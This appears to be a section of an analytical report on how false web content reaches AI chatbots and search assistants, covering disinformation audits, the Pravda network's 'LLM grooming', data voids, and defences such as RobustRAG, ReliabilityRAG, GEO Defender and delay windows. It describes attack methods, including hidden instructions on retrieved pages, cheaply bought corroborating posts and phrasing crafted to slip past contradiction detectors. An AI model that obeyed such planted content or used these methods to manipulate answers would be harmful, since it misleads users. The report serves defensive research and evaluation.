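
NPR asked its questions only in English, and some chatbots do worse in other languages. In a 2026 audit, NewsGuard found false claims in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. Both NPR and NewsGuard tested a claim about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. ChatGPT's answer to NPR was that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In NewsGuard's Mandarin test, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek repeated the claim and cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

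The age of the claims probably matters most. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, while some of the 15 claims NPR tested were seven months old, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who repeats its audits weeks later will probably get different results, partly because chatbots start to cite new debunks. It also attributes the good results of July 2025 to fewer breaking stories that month, which allowed fact-checks to keep up. The difference between 65% and 75% may therefore have little to do with the chatbots.

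### The dispute over the Pravda network

Old claims and obscure questions are also central to a dispute about the Pravda network. The network is a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it started in April 2022 and now covers 49 countries. NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, which spread 207 false claims.

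The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network's main goal in publishing so much was probably to influence AI systems, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). This tactic, known as "LLM grooming", can target training data or the pages that assistants find by searching. The network's small human audience fits this theory. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a Pravda site with fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

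NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) reports a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 of these (5%) supported a false claim. Another measure, links to Pravda sites, gave 34 answers (8%), of which four used the link to support the claim. The links came almost exclusively from Copilot, and only in reply to certain kinds of question:

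| Subject of the question | Answers | With a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure details from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if flooding the web had worked, Pravda links should have appeared for all three types. Instead, the links appeared where reputable outlets had written little or nothing, so the researchers blame data voids. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and scoring scheme, for using obscure prompts, and for counting a chatbot as having repeated a claim when it had flagged the claim as disinformation.

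NewsGuard defends its leading and malign prompts by arguing that real users have agendas too. It also argues that it catches claims while they are spreading, but that doesn't fit the March audit well, because those stories dated from as far back as April 2022. Even so, the chatbots' failure rate on Pravda prompts fell quickly, from 52% in March to 24% two months later, counting inconclusive answers as failures, according to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). In November, UTS (2025), an Australian university, published an informal retest of two of the original prompts, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

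The lower figures also have weaknesses. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary, and its 416 answers come from 13 questions asked 32 times each. The 5% excludes answers that might confuse a reader without endorsing the claim. Of the 30 other answers that linked to Pravda sites, about a third presented the sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

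The two sides are partly answering different questions. A data void can explain why an assistant finds a Pravda page, but not why somebody published it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda copies almost everything. I don't think that settles the matter of intent,

 because a publisher that copies millions of articles will fill many voids without choosing them. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, combines the two explanations and describes data voids as the places that hostile states may target. The numbers suggest that mass publishing achieves little on well-covered subjects and sometimes gets cited on neglected ones, whatever the network's aim.

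Evidence of intent is clearer outside Russia. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 reports within two days. The Israeli government paid the advertising firm that built the site nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The Guardian described the project as an effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. The volume and the payment are evidence of an attempt, but they are not evidence that any chatbot changed its answers.

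### Before and after a fact-check

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 false claims from eight influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the claims that a certified fact-checking organization had debunked, and 76% of the others. They repeated disinformation in 3% of the 2,268 responses and left it unclear whether the claim was true in another 16%.

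Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which other reporters also cover, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole 17-point difference. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that the corrections worked through training data, because the models echoed the fact-checks' wording. If so, corrections would not help with a claim published too recently for them to be in the training data.

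An assistant with web search could use a correction much sooner, if it finds the correction. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had assessed. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles greatly improved their accuracy. Web search helped less, and Google's models often failed to find useful sources.

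Most audits start too late to measure what happens before any correction exists. NewsGuard can test only claims that its analysts have noticed, and the newest claim NPR tested could have been up to two weeks old. An audit that begins after a correction has taken effect can give a reassuring result even if every assistant repeated the claim on the first day. This matters most for breaking news, which was the most successful strategy in the field experiment by Guerra and colleagues.

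One of NewsGuard's examples is from somewhat closer to the time a false claim first appeared. In June 2025, social media users claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown military aid to Iran. Talbot and Olson report that six of 11 chatbots repeated the claim as fact six days after it first appeared. By then, Britain's Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had also published it, so the chatbots weren't relying only on obscure pages.

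Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, has the most useful design for studying the early period. Since February 2026 it has asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing its fact-check, and again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. It doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

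Published fact-checks often improved the chatbots' answers. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model first accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real, but all three corrected themselves after the fact-check appeared. Grok and one Gemini model also changed their answers about an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, but two other Gemini models kept calling it real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

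OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface, not the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered on the first day.

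## Source reputation and corroboration as defences

On the first day of a false story, there may be no fact-check for an assistant to find. It can still judge a new page by who published it and whether other pages agree. Source reputation is a judgement of how far to trust a site or author, based on its record, age, links or editorial control. A corroboration requirement lets the assistant state a claim as fact only if several independent sources support it. An attacker can get around the first defence by posting on a trusted site that accepts content from strangers, and around the second by writing several of the sources.

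### Links, age and past accuracy

A search engine can estimate a site's reputation from the links that point to it. Google's original method, PageRank, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. An attacker's new domain has almost no links, so it scores badly. But links measure popularity better than accuracy. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) examined 15 gossip websites and found that 14 were in the top 15% of all websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by factual accuracy.

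A domain's age is easier to check. The website behind the "Edward Crabtree" story would have failed any age test because its domain was less than a day old when the story appeared. But an attacker can buy an old domain after its owner lets it lapse. Google bans this as "expired domain abuse" when the new content has little value and the main purpose is to manipulate rankings. One of its examples is casino content on a site that used to belong to an elementary school. There is little direct evidence of how much age helps by itself.

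Dong and colleagues, who all worked at Google, proposed scoring websites by the accuracy of their past claims. Their method, Knowledge-Based Trust, has four steps:

1. Sixteen programs extract simple facts from web pages, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".
2. Every site gets a starting accuracy, such as 80%.
3. For each fact, the system calculates which value is most probable, giving more weight to the more accurate sites.
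4. It recalculates each site's accuracy as the average probability of the values the site gives, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the scores settle.

This is circular, since a site's score depends on the scores of its facts, which depend in turn on the scores of the sites that state them. It works because many facts appear on more than one site, and accurate sites tend to agree. The method did better when the researchers used Freebase, a large database of facts, to set the starting scores. They also had to estimate each extraction program's error rate, because the programs made far more errors than the websites did.

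The weights in step 3 come from a simple model in which a site gives the true value with probability *A* and otherwise picks one of *n* false values at random. Each independent site that supports a value then multiplies that value's odds against a rival value by *nA*/(1 − *A*). With ten possible false values, a site that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 40, and one that is right half the time multiplies them by 10.

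The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and found almost no relationship between a site's accuracy score and its PageRank. They could score about 5.6 million of 26 million websites, but only about 6% of pages, because most pages yielded fewer than five usable facts. Today's language models could probably extract more. But the paper doesn't show that Google ever used the score to rank results, and the researchers didn't test the method against people trying to manipulate it.

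### Google's spam rules now cover AI answers

Google also lowers the standing of sites it catches breaking its spam rules. On 15 May 2026 it clarified that these rules apply to AI answers in its search engine, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. Schwartz reports in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* that the definition of spam, which already covered attempts to deceive users or to make Google rank content highly, was expanded to include attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

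PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, pointed out the next day that the update applied Google's existing rules and introduced no new ones. Several of those rules cover attacks described earlier, including the bans on hidden text, large numbers of low-value pages, and fake contact information for a legitimate business. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The rules don't apply to ChatGPT or Perplexity, although an assistant that gets its results from Google may benefit indirectly.

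PPC Land also lists "inauthentic mentions" of a brand among the banned practices, but Google's spam policy page contains no such rule. PPC Land quotes Google as saying that seeking such mentions is less helpful than it might seem, which is advice rather than a prohibition. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) lists a Google warning against manipulating mentions for AI as a separate story from the spam clarification.

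There is little public evidence of enforcement. Google's automated spam detection, which includes an AI system called SpamBrain, runs constantly, and Google announces larger improvements to it as spam updates. One update rolled out in 19.5 hours in March 2026, before the clarification, and Google didn't disclose what kind of spam it targeted. Search Engine Roundtable reported on 26 June that another had finished, but didn't connect it to AI answers. Since April, Google has also been able to issue manual penalties based on reports from the public.

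Google's changelog for the following months lists no sites penalised for manipulating AI answers and gives no count of penalties. Google may still have penalised some, since it rarely publicises individual cases. The planted support numbers that Israeli researchers reported in September suggest that the rules hadn't stopped the practice, but some of those answers may date from before May. A delay in enforcement would not be unusual. According to PPC Land, Google introduced a rule against exploiting another site's reputation in March 2024, began enforcing it by hand two months later, and was still developing automated detection in 2025.

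### A stranger on a trusted site

Google generally presumes that a page, including a new one, matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. This is sensible for a newspaper, whose editors are responsible for everything it publishes, but risky for a site where anyone can open an account.

Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 articles, of which 9,800 are accurate. New accounts wrote 300 of the articles, and 150 of those are false. The platform is 98% accurate, but an article from a new account is as likely to be false as true. A score for the whole domain therefore overrates an article that an attacker posts from a new account, because the score mostly reflects other people's articles.

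In the field experiments by the Fudan team and by Guerra and colleagues, false pages generally did better on often-cited or established sites. Scammers can also publish on a trusted site without an account by hacking it.

Google's site reputation policy addresses part of the problem. It applies when someone places content on another site mainly to exploit that site's ranking, as with payday-loan reviews on an educational site. But it exempts forums, comment sections and other places designed for user-generated content, as well as press-release services. Separate rules prohibit spam by users, but a well-written article about an invented fuel-tank technology doesn't look much like spam. For results shown in the European Economic Area, Google doesn't impose manual penalties under the policy, but it may rank the section with the third-party content separately from the rest of the site.

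One remedy is to score the author or the section instead of the domain, but smaller units have shorter records. Dong and colleagues faced this problem with web pages, and their system could merge pages with fewer than five facts into larger units and split units with more than 10,000. A new account on a publishing platform may have made no earlier claims to check, so a scoring system has to give it either a default score or the platform's score.

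Account histories can also mislead, because a paid seller can post from older accounts. Liu and colleagues suggest treating an abrupt change of subject as a warning sign, but they haven't tested how many honest accounts this would flag.

### An honest site with no record

A strict reputation rule also excludes honest publishers. Dong and colleagues randomly chose 100 websites with very high accuracy scores, checked a sample of facts from each, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an assistant that required this would have rejected the other 65, or 76%. These sites weren't necessarily new, but new sites would probably do even worse because they have had less time to attract links.

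Gemini may already make this kind of mistake. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, it rarely showed pages from the new sites. That was the right result because every page was false, but Gemini would presumably have shown an honest local reporter's new site on the same free hosting service just as rarely.

An accuracy score is a little fairer to newcomers than a link score, because a search engine can check a new site's facts before the site has any readers, while other people usually have to discover a site before they link to it. But a new site still needs a starting score. If unknown sites start at 80%, an attacker can abandon a domain once its score falls and start again on another. If they start near zero, the attacker gains nothing by switching, but the first accurate report of a chemical leak may go unused because it came from a new site.

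An assistant could also use the new page but tell the reader that the claim comes from one unfamiliar site. This keeps the information available and adds only one sentence to the answer, but most of the answers that used planted pages in the same experiment did not include such a warning.

Google offers another partial solution by letting users choose preferred sources. On 27 May 2026, Google said it was extending the feature to AI Overviews and AI Mode. A reader who knows a good new site can therefore choose it before other sites link to it. This doesn't help readers who haven't heard of the site, and users can also choose bad sources.

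### One page, one vote

Corroboration doesn't require the assistant to know anything about a publisher. The usual design has the model read each page separately, so that one page can't change how the model reads the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a version called RobustRAG. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for writing answers from retrieved documents.) It works in three steps:

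1. The search returns a list of pages, typically ten.
2. The model answers the question once from each page alone, or replies "I don't know" if the page contains nothing relevant.
3. The system combines the separate answers.

A hidden instruction on one page to ignore all other sources now has no effect on the other nine answers, because the model doesn't see that page when it writes them.

For a multiple-choice question, the system can simply count votes. With *m* attacker pages in the results, the true answer is certain to win if, for every rival answer,

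*honest votes for the true answer − honest votes for the rival > m*

This holds because the attacker can add at most *m* votes to a rival. The honest votes are those still in the results after the attack, since attacker pages push some honest pages off the list. The table applies the condition to four cases.

| Honest votes for the true answer | Honest votes for the strongest rival | Attacker pages | Worst result |
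|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 | True answer wins 7–3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Tie, 5–5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | Tie, 5–5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | False answer wins 1–0 |

In the first case, three of the ten pages are hostile and seven are honest and correct. The honest margin is seven, which is more than three, so the attack fails whatever the hostile pages contain. In the second case, two of the seven honest pages are out of date and give the same wrong answer. The attacker can support that answer and force a tie, five pages to five. Honest mistakes therefore make an attack easier, and they are common in breaking news.

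The last case is a data void. The Ulvexa post is the only page about Ulvexa, so no other page can outvote it, and reading it in isolation doesn't change the result. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that even a person couldn't find the right answer from the retrieved pages alone unless the useful honest pages outnumbered the malicious ones.

Most questions don't come with a list of possible answers, so RobustRAG also has a version designed to count "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" as votes for the same answer. It extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages again. Another version combines the model's predictions for each successive word of the answer.

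The keyword version's default settings for short answers make the data-void problem worse. To be kept, a keyword must appear in at least three of the pages' answers or 20% of them, whichever is lower. If all ten pages give an answer, a keyword needs to appear in two. If nine pages yield "I don't know" and only the Ulvexa post gives an answer, the minimum falls to 0.2, and every keyword from the post is kept. The researchers lower the threshold so that the system doesn't discard everything when few pages are useful. A fixed minimum of three would stop the single Ulvexa post, but it would also suppress a genuine product recall that only the manufacturer had announced so far.

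The default also means that the keyword version is not a strict majority vote. With seven honest pages and three hostile ones, a false keyword shared by all three hostile pages would survive alongside the true one, and the model would have to choose between them.

### How well isolation works in tests

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with one malicious page among ten. With no attack, the language model Mistral-7B correctly answered 69% of 100 short-answer questions about current events without the defence and 71% with the keyword version. They also proved that 38% of the answers would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote on one page. This guarantee matters because a defence that stops known attacks may fail against a new one.

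The defence protected against actual attacks much better than its guaranteed minimum. Hidden instructions made an undefended Llama 2 model give the attacker's answer to 97% of the same questions, and the keyword version of the defence cut this to 12%. Attacks using false facts succeeded 76% of the time without the defence and 11% with it. The guarantee no longer held when five of the ten pages were malicious, as the voting condition implies.

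RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system and lost detail in longer answers. On a test that asked for short biographies, Llama 2's quality score fell from 71.8 to 62.2 with the keyword version and to 70.6 with the version that combines word predictions.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep more of the original text and to combine corroboration with reputation. It also starts by getting a separate answer from each page. A smaller model then compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The system looks for the largest group of pages with no contradictions and passes their full text to the main model. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages, so it would choose pages 1, 2 and 3 over pages 1, 2 and 5.

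Given seven correct pages and three hostile ones, a perfect contradiction detector would always select the seven correct pages. Real detectors make mistakes, and the researchers' formal guarantee for an imperfect detector holds only when there are many pages and at most a fifth of them are hostile.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o-mini on current-events questions when one of ten pages contained injected instructions.

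| Defence | No attack | Top page malicious | Tenth page malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG differ only slightly under attack, and some of the differences could be due to chance. ReliabilityRAG's advantage is clearer when the task is writing biographies. When the tenth page was malicious, the undefended model's quality score fell from 81 to 10, while ReliabilityRAG scored 79 and RobustRAG 61. With ten pages and Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG increased the typical response time from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, which few users would notice.

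Shen and colleagues also tested two methods designed to handle noisy or conflicting sources. With one of these, AstuteRAG, a small Llama model answered 66% of the current-events questions correctly when there was no attack and 3% when the top page was malicious. The same model with no defence scored 48% under that attack. A method that helps with honest disagreement between sources can therefore make deliberate manipulation much more effective.

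ReliabilityRAG's reliance on rankings can also help an attacker. For larger searches, the system repeatedly draws small groups from 50 pages, choosing higher-ranked pages more often. At the paper's settings, it draws the top page at least once in about 99% of searches and the last page in about 2%. The researchers found that a malicious page ended up in the selected material for 61% of questions when it ranked first and under 1% when it ranked last. Favouring higher-ranked pages is worthwhile if search engines keep attackers out of the top results, but in a data void the attacker's page may well rank first.

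An attacker can also avoid an open contradiction. The researchers tried pages that made the model answer "A or B", where A was true and B was false. The detector rarely flagged these pages, and a malicious top page got through for 72% of questions instead of 61%. The final answers didn't get worse, because the model still usually answered A. But in shopping advice, adding a product may be all the attacker wants. A page that recommends an invented keyboard alongside three good ones doesn't necessarily contradict a page that recommends only the three.

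### When ten pages are really one source

Voting across sources works only if the sources are independent. The seller in the Fudan study published 13 posts for $14, so false corroboration can cost about a dollar a page. Such agreement can also sway models, as it did Gemini 3 Flash in the tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues.

Honest publishers also copy each other, so if 50 newspapers print the same news agency report, a reader has only one account of what happened. The blog posts, preprints and journal article that presented bixonimania as a real disease all traced back to one researcher.

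With the weights from Knowledge-Based Trust, copying between sites can reverse which answer is favoured. Suppose a site that is right 80% of the time says a museum opened in 1912, while two sites that are each right half the time say 1921. If the two sites are independent, their combined weight is 10 × 10 = 100 against the first site's 40, so the odds favour 1921 by 5 to 2. If one copied the other, their combined weight is only 10, and the odds favour 1912 by 4 to 1. The pages may not reveal whether copying occurred.

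Counting domains instead of pages catches only the simplest cases. The roughly 150 websites of the Pravda network would still count as 150 sources. Counting owners would reduce them to one, but domain registrations often conceal the owner, and sites with different owners can still copy the same press release.

Copy detection looks for signs that one source depends on another. Identical wording is the easiest sign to spot, but an attacker can have an AI system rewrite each page. Shared mistakes are harder to disguise. If two independent sites are each right 80% of the time, and every fact has ten equally likely false values, they will both be right about a given fact 64% of the time and make the same mistake 0.4% of the time. If one site copies the other, those figures rise to 80% and 20%. Copying therefore makes a shared correct fact only 1.25 times as likely, but a shared mistake 50 times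 as likely.

Many people independently believe the same myths, so a shared popular error is weaker evidence of copying than a shared odd one. The method also requires a way to identify errors, and enough of them to compare. An attacker's new site with one article provides almost nothing to compare, and in a data void there may be no reliable record to check claims against.

Copying is also hard to detect at scale. In 2015, Dong and colleagues described detection across billions of web sources as unsolved, and their own calculations assumed that sites were independent. An assistant that retrieves ten pages has an easier task because it has only 45 pairs to compare. But those pages may contain too few facts to reveal copying, so a search company would still need to build records of the sites beforehand.

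Liu and colleagues also suggest looking for signs of coordination between accounts, such as near-identical posts on several platforms or posts published within minutes of each other. But honest pages can show the same signs. When a company lifts an embargo on a new phone, dozens of independent reviews may appear in the same hour. The researchers stress that these signs can be useful for choosing which pages to investigate but don't prove that anyone paid for the pages.

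### GEO Defender and pages with no false claims

Corroboration is little help when an attacker gets an accurate page cited by rewriting it to suit an AI system's preferences without changing its facts, for example by giving it a more authoritative tone. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced GEO Defender in September 2026 to target this kind of attack.

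The defence has two parts. For the first, the researchers trained an addition to a small reranking model to place both the original page and another relevant page above the rewritten version of the original. The second is a set of written rules that the main model receives with the search results. Another language model develops these rules by comparing cases where the defence worked with cases where it missed an attack or rejected good sources. The rules describe both suspicious patterns and signs that a source is sound. Both parts needed only 36 training examples.

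The test used 88 questions and seven ways of rewriting a page, which gave 616 cases. Each search returned nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page, and the reranker passed five of the ten to the main model. Across five 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of answers that cited the rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. The defence also worked on four rewriting methods that were not used in its training.

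Simpler defences did badly. A filter for unusual text caught only 15 of the 616 rewritten pages and wrongly flagged 252 ordinary ones. A general warning about manipulated sources reduced the average attack rate only to 47%.

The researchers also counted how many citations of ordinary pages each answer kept, compared with an answer to the same question without an attack. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

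| Defence | Answers citing the rewritten page | Citations of ordinary pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| General warning | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| New reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written rules only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both parts of GEO Defender | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The new reranker provides most of the protection and loses very few citations of ordinary pages. Adding the rules halves the remaining attacks but loses another 12 points of those citations. A company that cared more about keeping good sources might prefer the reranker alone.

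The five models averaged 94.1%, but three of them scored between 87% and 88%. The other two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, scored 105% and 104%, meaning they cited more ordinary pages than in the comparison answers. The measure counts citations without checking that they go to the same pages, so an assistant could replace a good source with a weaker one and still score 100%. Average answer quality barely changed, but the judging model rated about a quarter of the defended answers worse than the comparison answers and about a quarter better.

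The test counts demoting a rewritten page as a success, but this may be the defence's most important loss, because the rewritten pages kept the facts of ordinary web pages. Many honest businesses use the same techniques on their own sites, and GEO Defender would presumably demote those pages too. Li and colleagues distinguish optimization from manipulation by intent, but a reranker's only input is the text. Every test search also contained a rewritten page, so the results don't show how many good sources the defence would reject when there is no attack.

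The test also doesn't show that GEO Defender can stop false claims. It might demote a fabricated clinical trial written in the typical GEO style, but a plainly worded lie could pass. Li and colleagues mention other recent defences, such as TrustRAG, which filters suspected poisoned text, and GRADA, which reranks pages by their relationships to each other. They argue that these methods depend on signs that a purely stylistic attack doesn't leave. An assistant would therefore probably need separate defences against false content and manipulative style.

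### Proposals without test results

The published tests of RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and GEO Defender used prepared search results and were not run inside a commercial assistant. Several other ideas have no test results.

Shen and colleagues suggest that an assistant could detect when two groups of highly ranked pages support different answers, then present both answers or ask the user a question. Their system now chooses the larger group, or the higher-ranked one in a tie. Presenting both answers would suit a genuine dispute, but it could make a false claim look like one side of a debate, as some chatbot answers did with stories from the Pravda network.

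Liu and colleagues make three main suggestions for AI search companies, and say they have tested none of them. Companies could limit how much any one domain contributes to an answer, give less weight to recent user-generated content, and look for sudden clusters of new pages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the per-domain limit could worsen answers to narrow questions for which one specialist site is the best source.

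A limit on citations per domain would also be easy to evade. Doubao cited about seven planted posts in each answer about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, all on different platforms, so even a limit of one per domain would not have excluded any of them.

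## Delay windows and the cost of stale answers

When an attacker's page is the only one on its subject, an assistant has nothing to compare it with, but it can wait before using it. A delay window is a fixed period after publication during which the assistant doesn't use a page, or uses it only with a warning. This gives people time to find and remove false pages. No major assistant appears to have a published rule like this, so the best evidence comes from Wikipedia, software packages and domain names, where new material often already has to wait. Waiting a day works very well in some of these systems because somebody checks the new material, but nobody does this for most web pages.

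### A simple model of waiting

The following model is an illustration with invented rates, not a result from any study. Suppose people find and remove a false page at a constant rate of λ per day. The chance that the page is still up after *t* days is then exp(−λ*t*), and the average page lasts 1/λ days. Let *L* be the ordinary publication-to-answer time and *W* the length of the window, both in days from publication. The assistant can use the page once both periods have passed. If *q* answers a day would repeat the claim, demand is steady and a removal takes effect at once, the expected total is

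*false answers = (q/λ) × exp(−λ × max(L, W))*

The table shows the effect of a seven-day window when *L* is one day and *q* is 100.

| λ per day | Average life of the page | False answers without a window | False answers with a window | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 days | 121 | 6 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 10 days | 905 | 497 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 100 days | 9,900 | 9,324 | 6% |

The window prevents the largest number of false answers (576) in the last row, because that page would have stayed up for nearly the whole week. But the page still misleads more than 9,000 people afterwards.

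A delay window shorter than *L* has no effect. A one-week window would have made no difference to Yesilyurt's new domain if its pages took the full ten days to reach ChatGPT, but it would have mattered a lot for the $14 campaign that reached Doubao within 88 minutes. Delay windows are therefore mainly a defence against the fastest attacks.

### Somebody has to look

Waiting helps only if someone examines the page in the meantime. Programmers argued about this in April 2026, because many of them now use a "dependency cooldown", which means waiting a few days before installing new versions of the software packages their programs depend on. Cal Paterson objected in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that the practice relies on other people installing the new version at once and getting hacked.

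Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports the reply from William Woodruff, who had recommended a seven-day cooldown. Woodruff argued that cooldown users are free-riding on security companies, not on careless programmers, because those companies make money by finding malware first and so scan new packages anyway.

That reply is weaker for AI search. A scanner can look for code that steals passwords, but nothing in the Ulvexa post's text shows that its clinical trial is invented. Few companies make money by checking claims about obscure supplements.

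A window could even reduce scrutiny. If most people come across a page through AI answers, hiding it for a week also hides it from the people who might complain. In the model, λ would be zero until the window ended, and the page would mislead as many people as it would without a window, but six days later.

Paterson instead proposes an upload queue, in which a package registry receives a new version immediately but withholds it from the public while scanners and volunteers check it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, makes packages wait at least 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" edition. Paterson also suggests notifying a package's maintainers when a version enters the queue, so they notice if someone else uploaded it.

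A search company could do something similar by crawling new pages at once but keeping them out of AI answers until it has checked them. It could also alert an airline whenever a new page lists a customer service number for that airline. The airline would know immediately whether the number was false and would have a strong reason to respond.

### How long hoaxes last on Wikipedia

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoax articles that editors had found and deleted from the English Wikipedia. Trusted volunteers check new articles, 80% within an hour. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of this check, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month, but 1% lasted more than a year.

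The removal rate fell sharply after the first day. Only 8% of the hoaxes survived that day, but those that did had a 90% chance of surviving another day and a 50% chance of surviving another month. Editors remove the easy cases quickly, so the hoaxes that remain are the ones they find hard to spot.

This makes a short window much more valuable than an extension of it. Waiting one day keeps out 92% of the hoaxes, while waiting a week keeps out only another 2%. The effect on exposure can be estimated by counting "hoax-days", where one hoax online for one day is one hoax-day:

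- Between days 1 and 7, at most 8% of the hoaxes are still up. The extra six days therefore prevent at most 0.48 hoax-days per original hoax (6 × 0.08).
- Between days 7 and 365, the survivors account for at least 4.27 hoax-days per original hoax (23 × 0.04 + 335 × 0.01).

If demand is steady, lengthening the wait from one day to seven reduces the remaining exposure by at most 10%. A constant-rate model fitted to the first day would predict a reduction of more than 99.99%.

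These figures probably make Wikipedia look better than it is, because they leave out hoaxes that nobody has found. They also cover whole articles about invented subjects, not false sentences in genuine articles. They are hard to apply to AI search mainly because nobody patrols an ordinary blog.

Having more readers wouldn't necessarily remove the need for a delay window. Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, editors caught the more widely read ones only slightly sooner. In a separate test, people saw a hoax next to a genuine article and couldn't search the web. They picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

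A program reached 86%, partly by using the creator's editing history and earlier mentions of the subject in other articles. A search company could run a similar check during a delay window. The Ulvexa post would look suspicious because nobody had mentioned Ulvexa before, but a page about a real new product would look suspicious for the same reason.

### Wikipedia's 90-day rule

English Wikipedia also has something close to a delay window for search engines. According to *Reviewed new articles not indexed on Google*, a discussion on Wikimedia's bug tracker, Phabricator, new articles carry a "noindex" tag unless they were written by trusted editors. The tag tells search engines to leave an article out, and it stays until a volunteer approves the article or 90 days pass.

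The rule combines the wait with a review, so a good article doesn't have to wait the full 90 days. But a hoax that nobody has reviewed still becomes eligible on day 90. The tag also applies only to new articles, so it doesn't stop a false edit to an old one. Wikipedia's software adds the tag when displaying the web page, so an assistant that gets the article's text from a data feed may never receive it.

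A delay can also last much longer than its designers intended. A user created an article on the Nova Scotia Guard on 1 July 2025, and a volunteer approved it on 6 September. In February 2026, more than five months later, it was still missing from Google, although DuckDuckGo had it. The Wikimedia developer investigating the problem suspects that Google crawls some articles within minutes, finds the tag and then rarely returns to check whether the tag is still there.

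On 31 March, the developer sent Google a list of the site's pages. About 300,000 pages entered Google's index between 3 and 6 April, although it's unclear from the discussion how many of them the tag had held up. An AI company that introduced a delay window would face the same problem of making sure good pages return on time.

### Waiting periods for software

Software packages provide the strongest evidence for short delay windows. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The remaining version has no known removal time.

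The sample comes from public write-ups, so it excludes undiscovered attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant malicious code or sabotage by a package's own maintainer.

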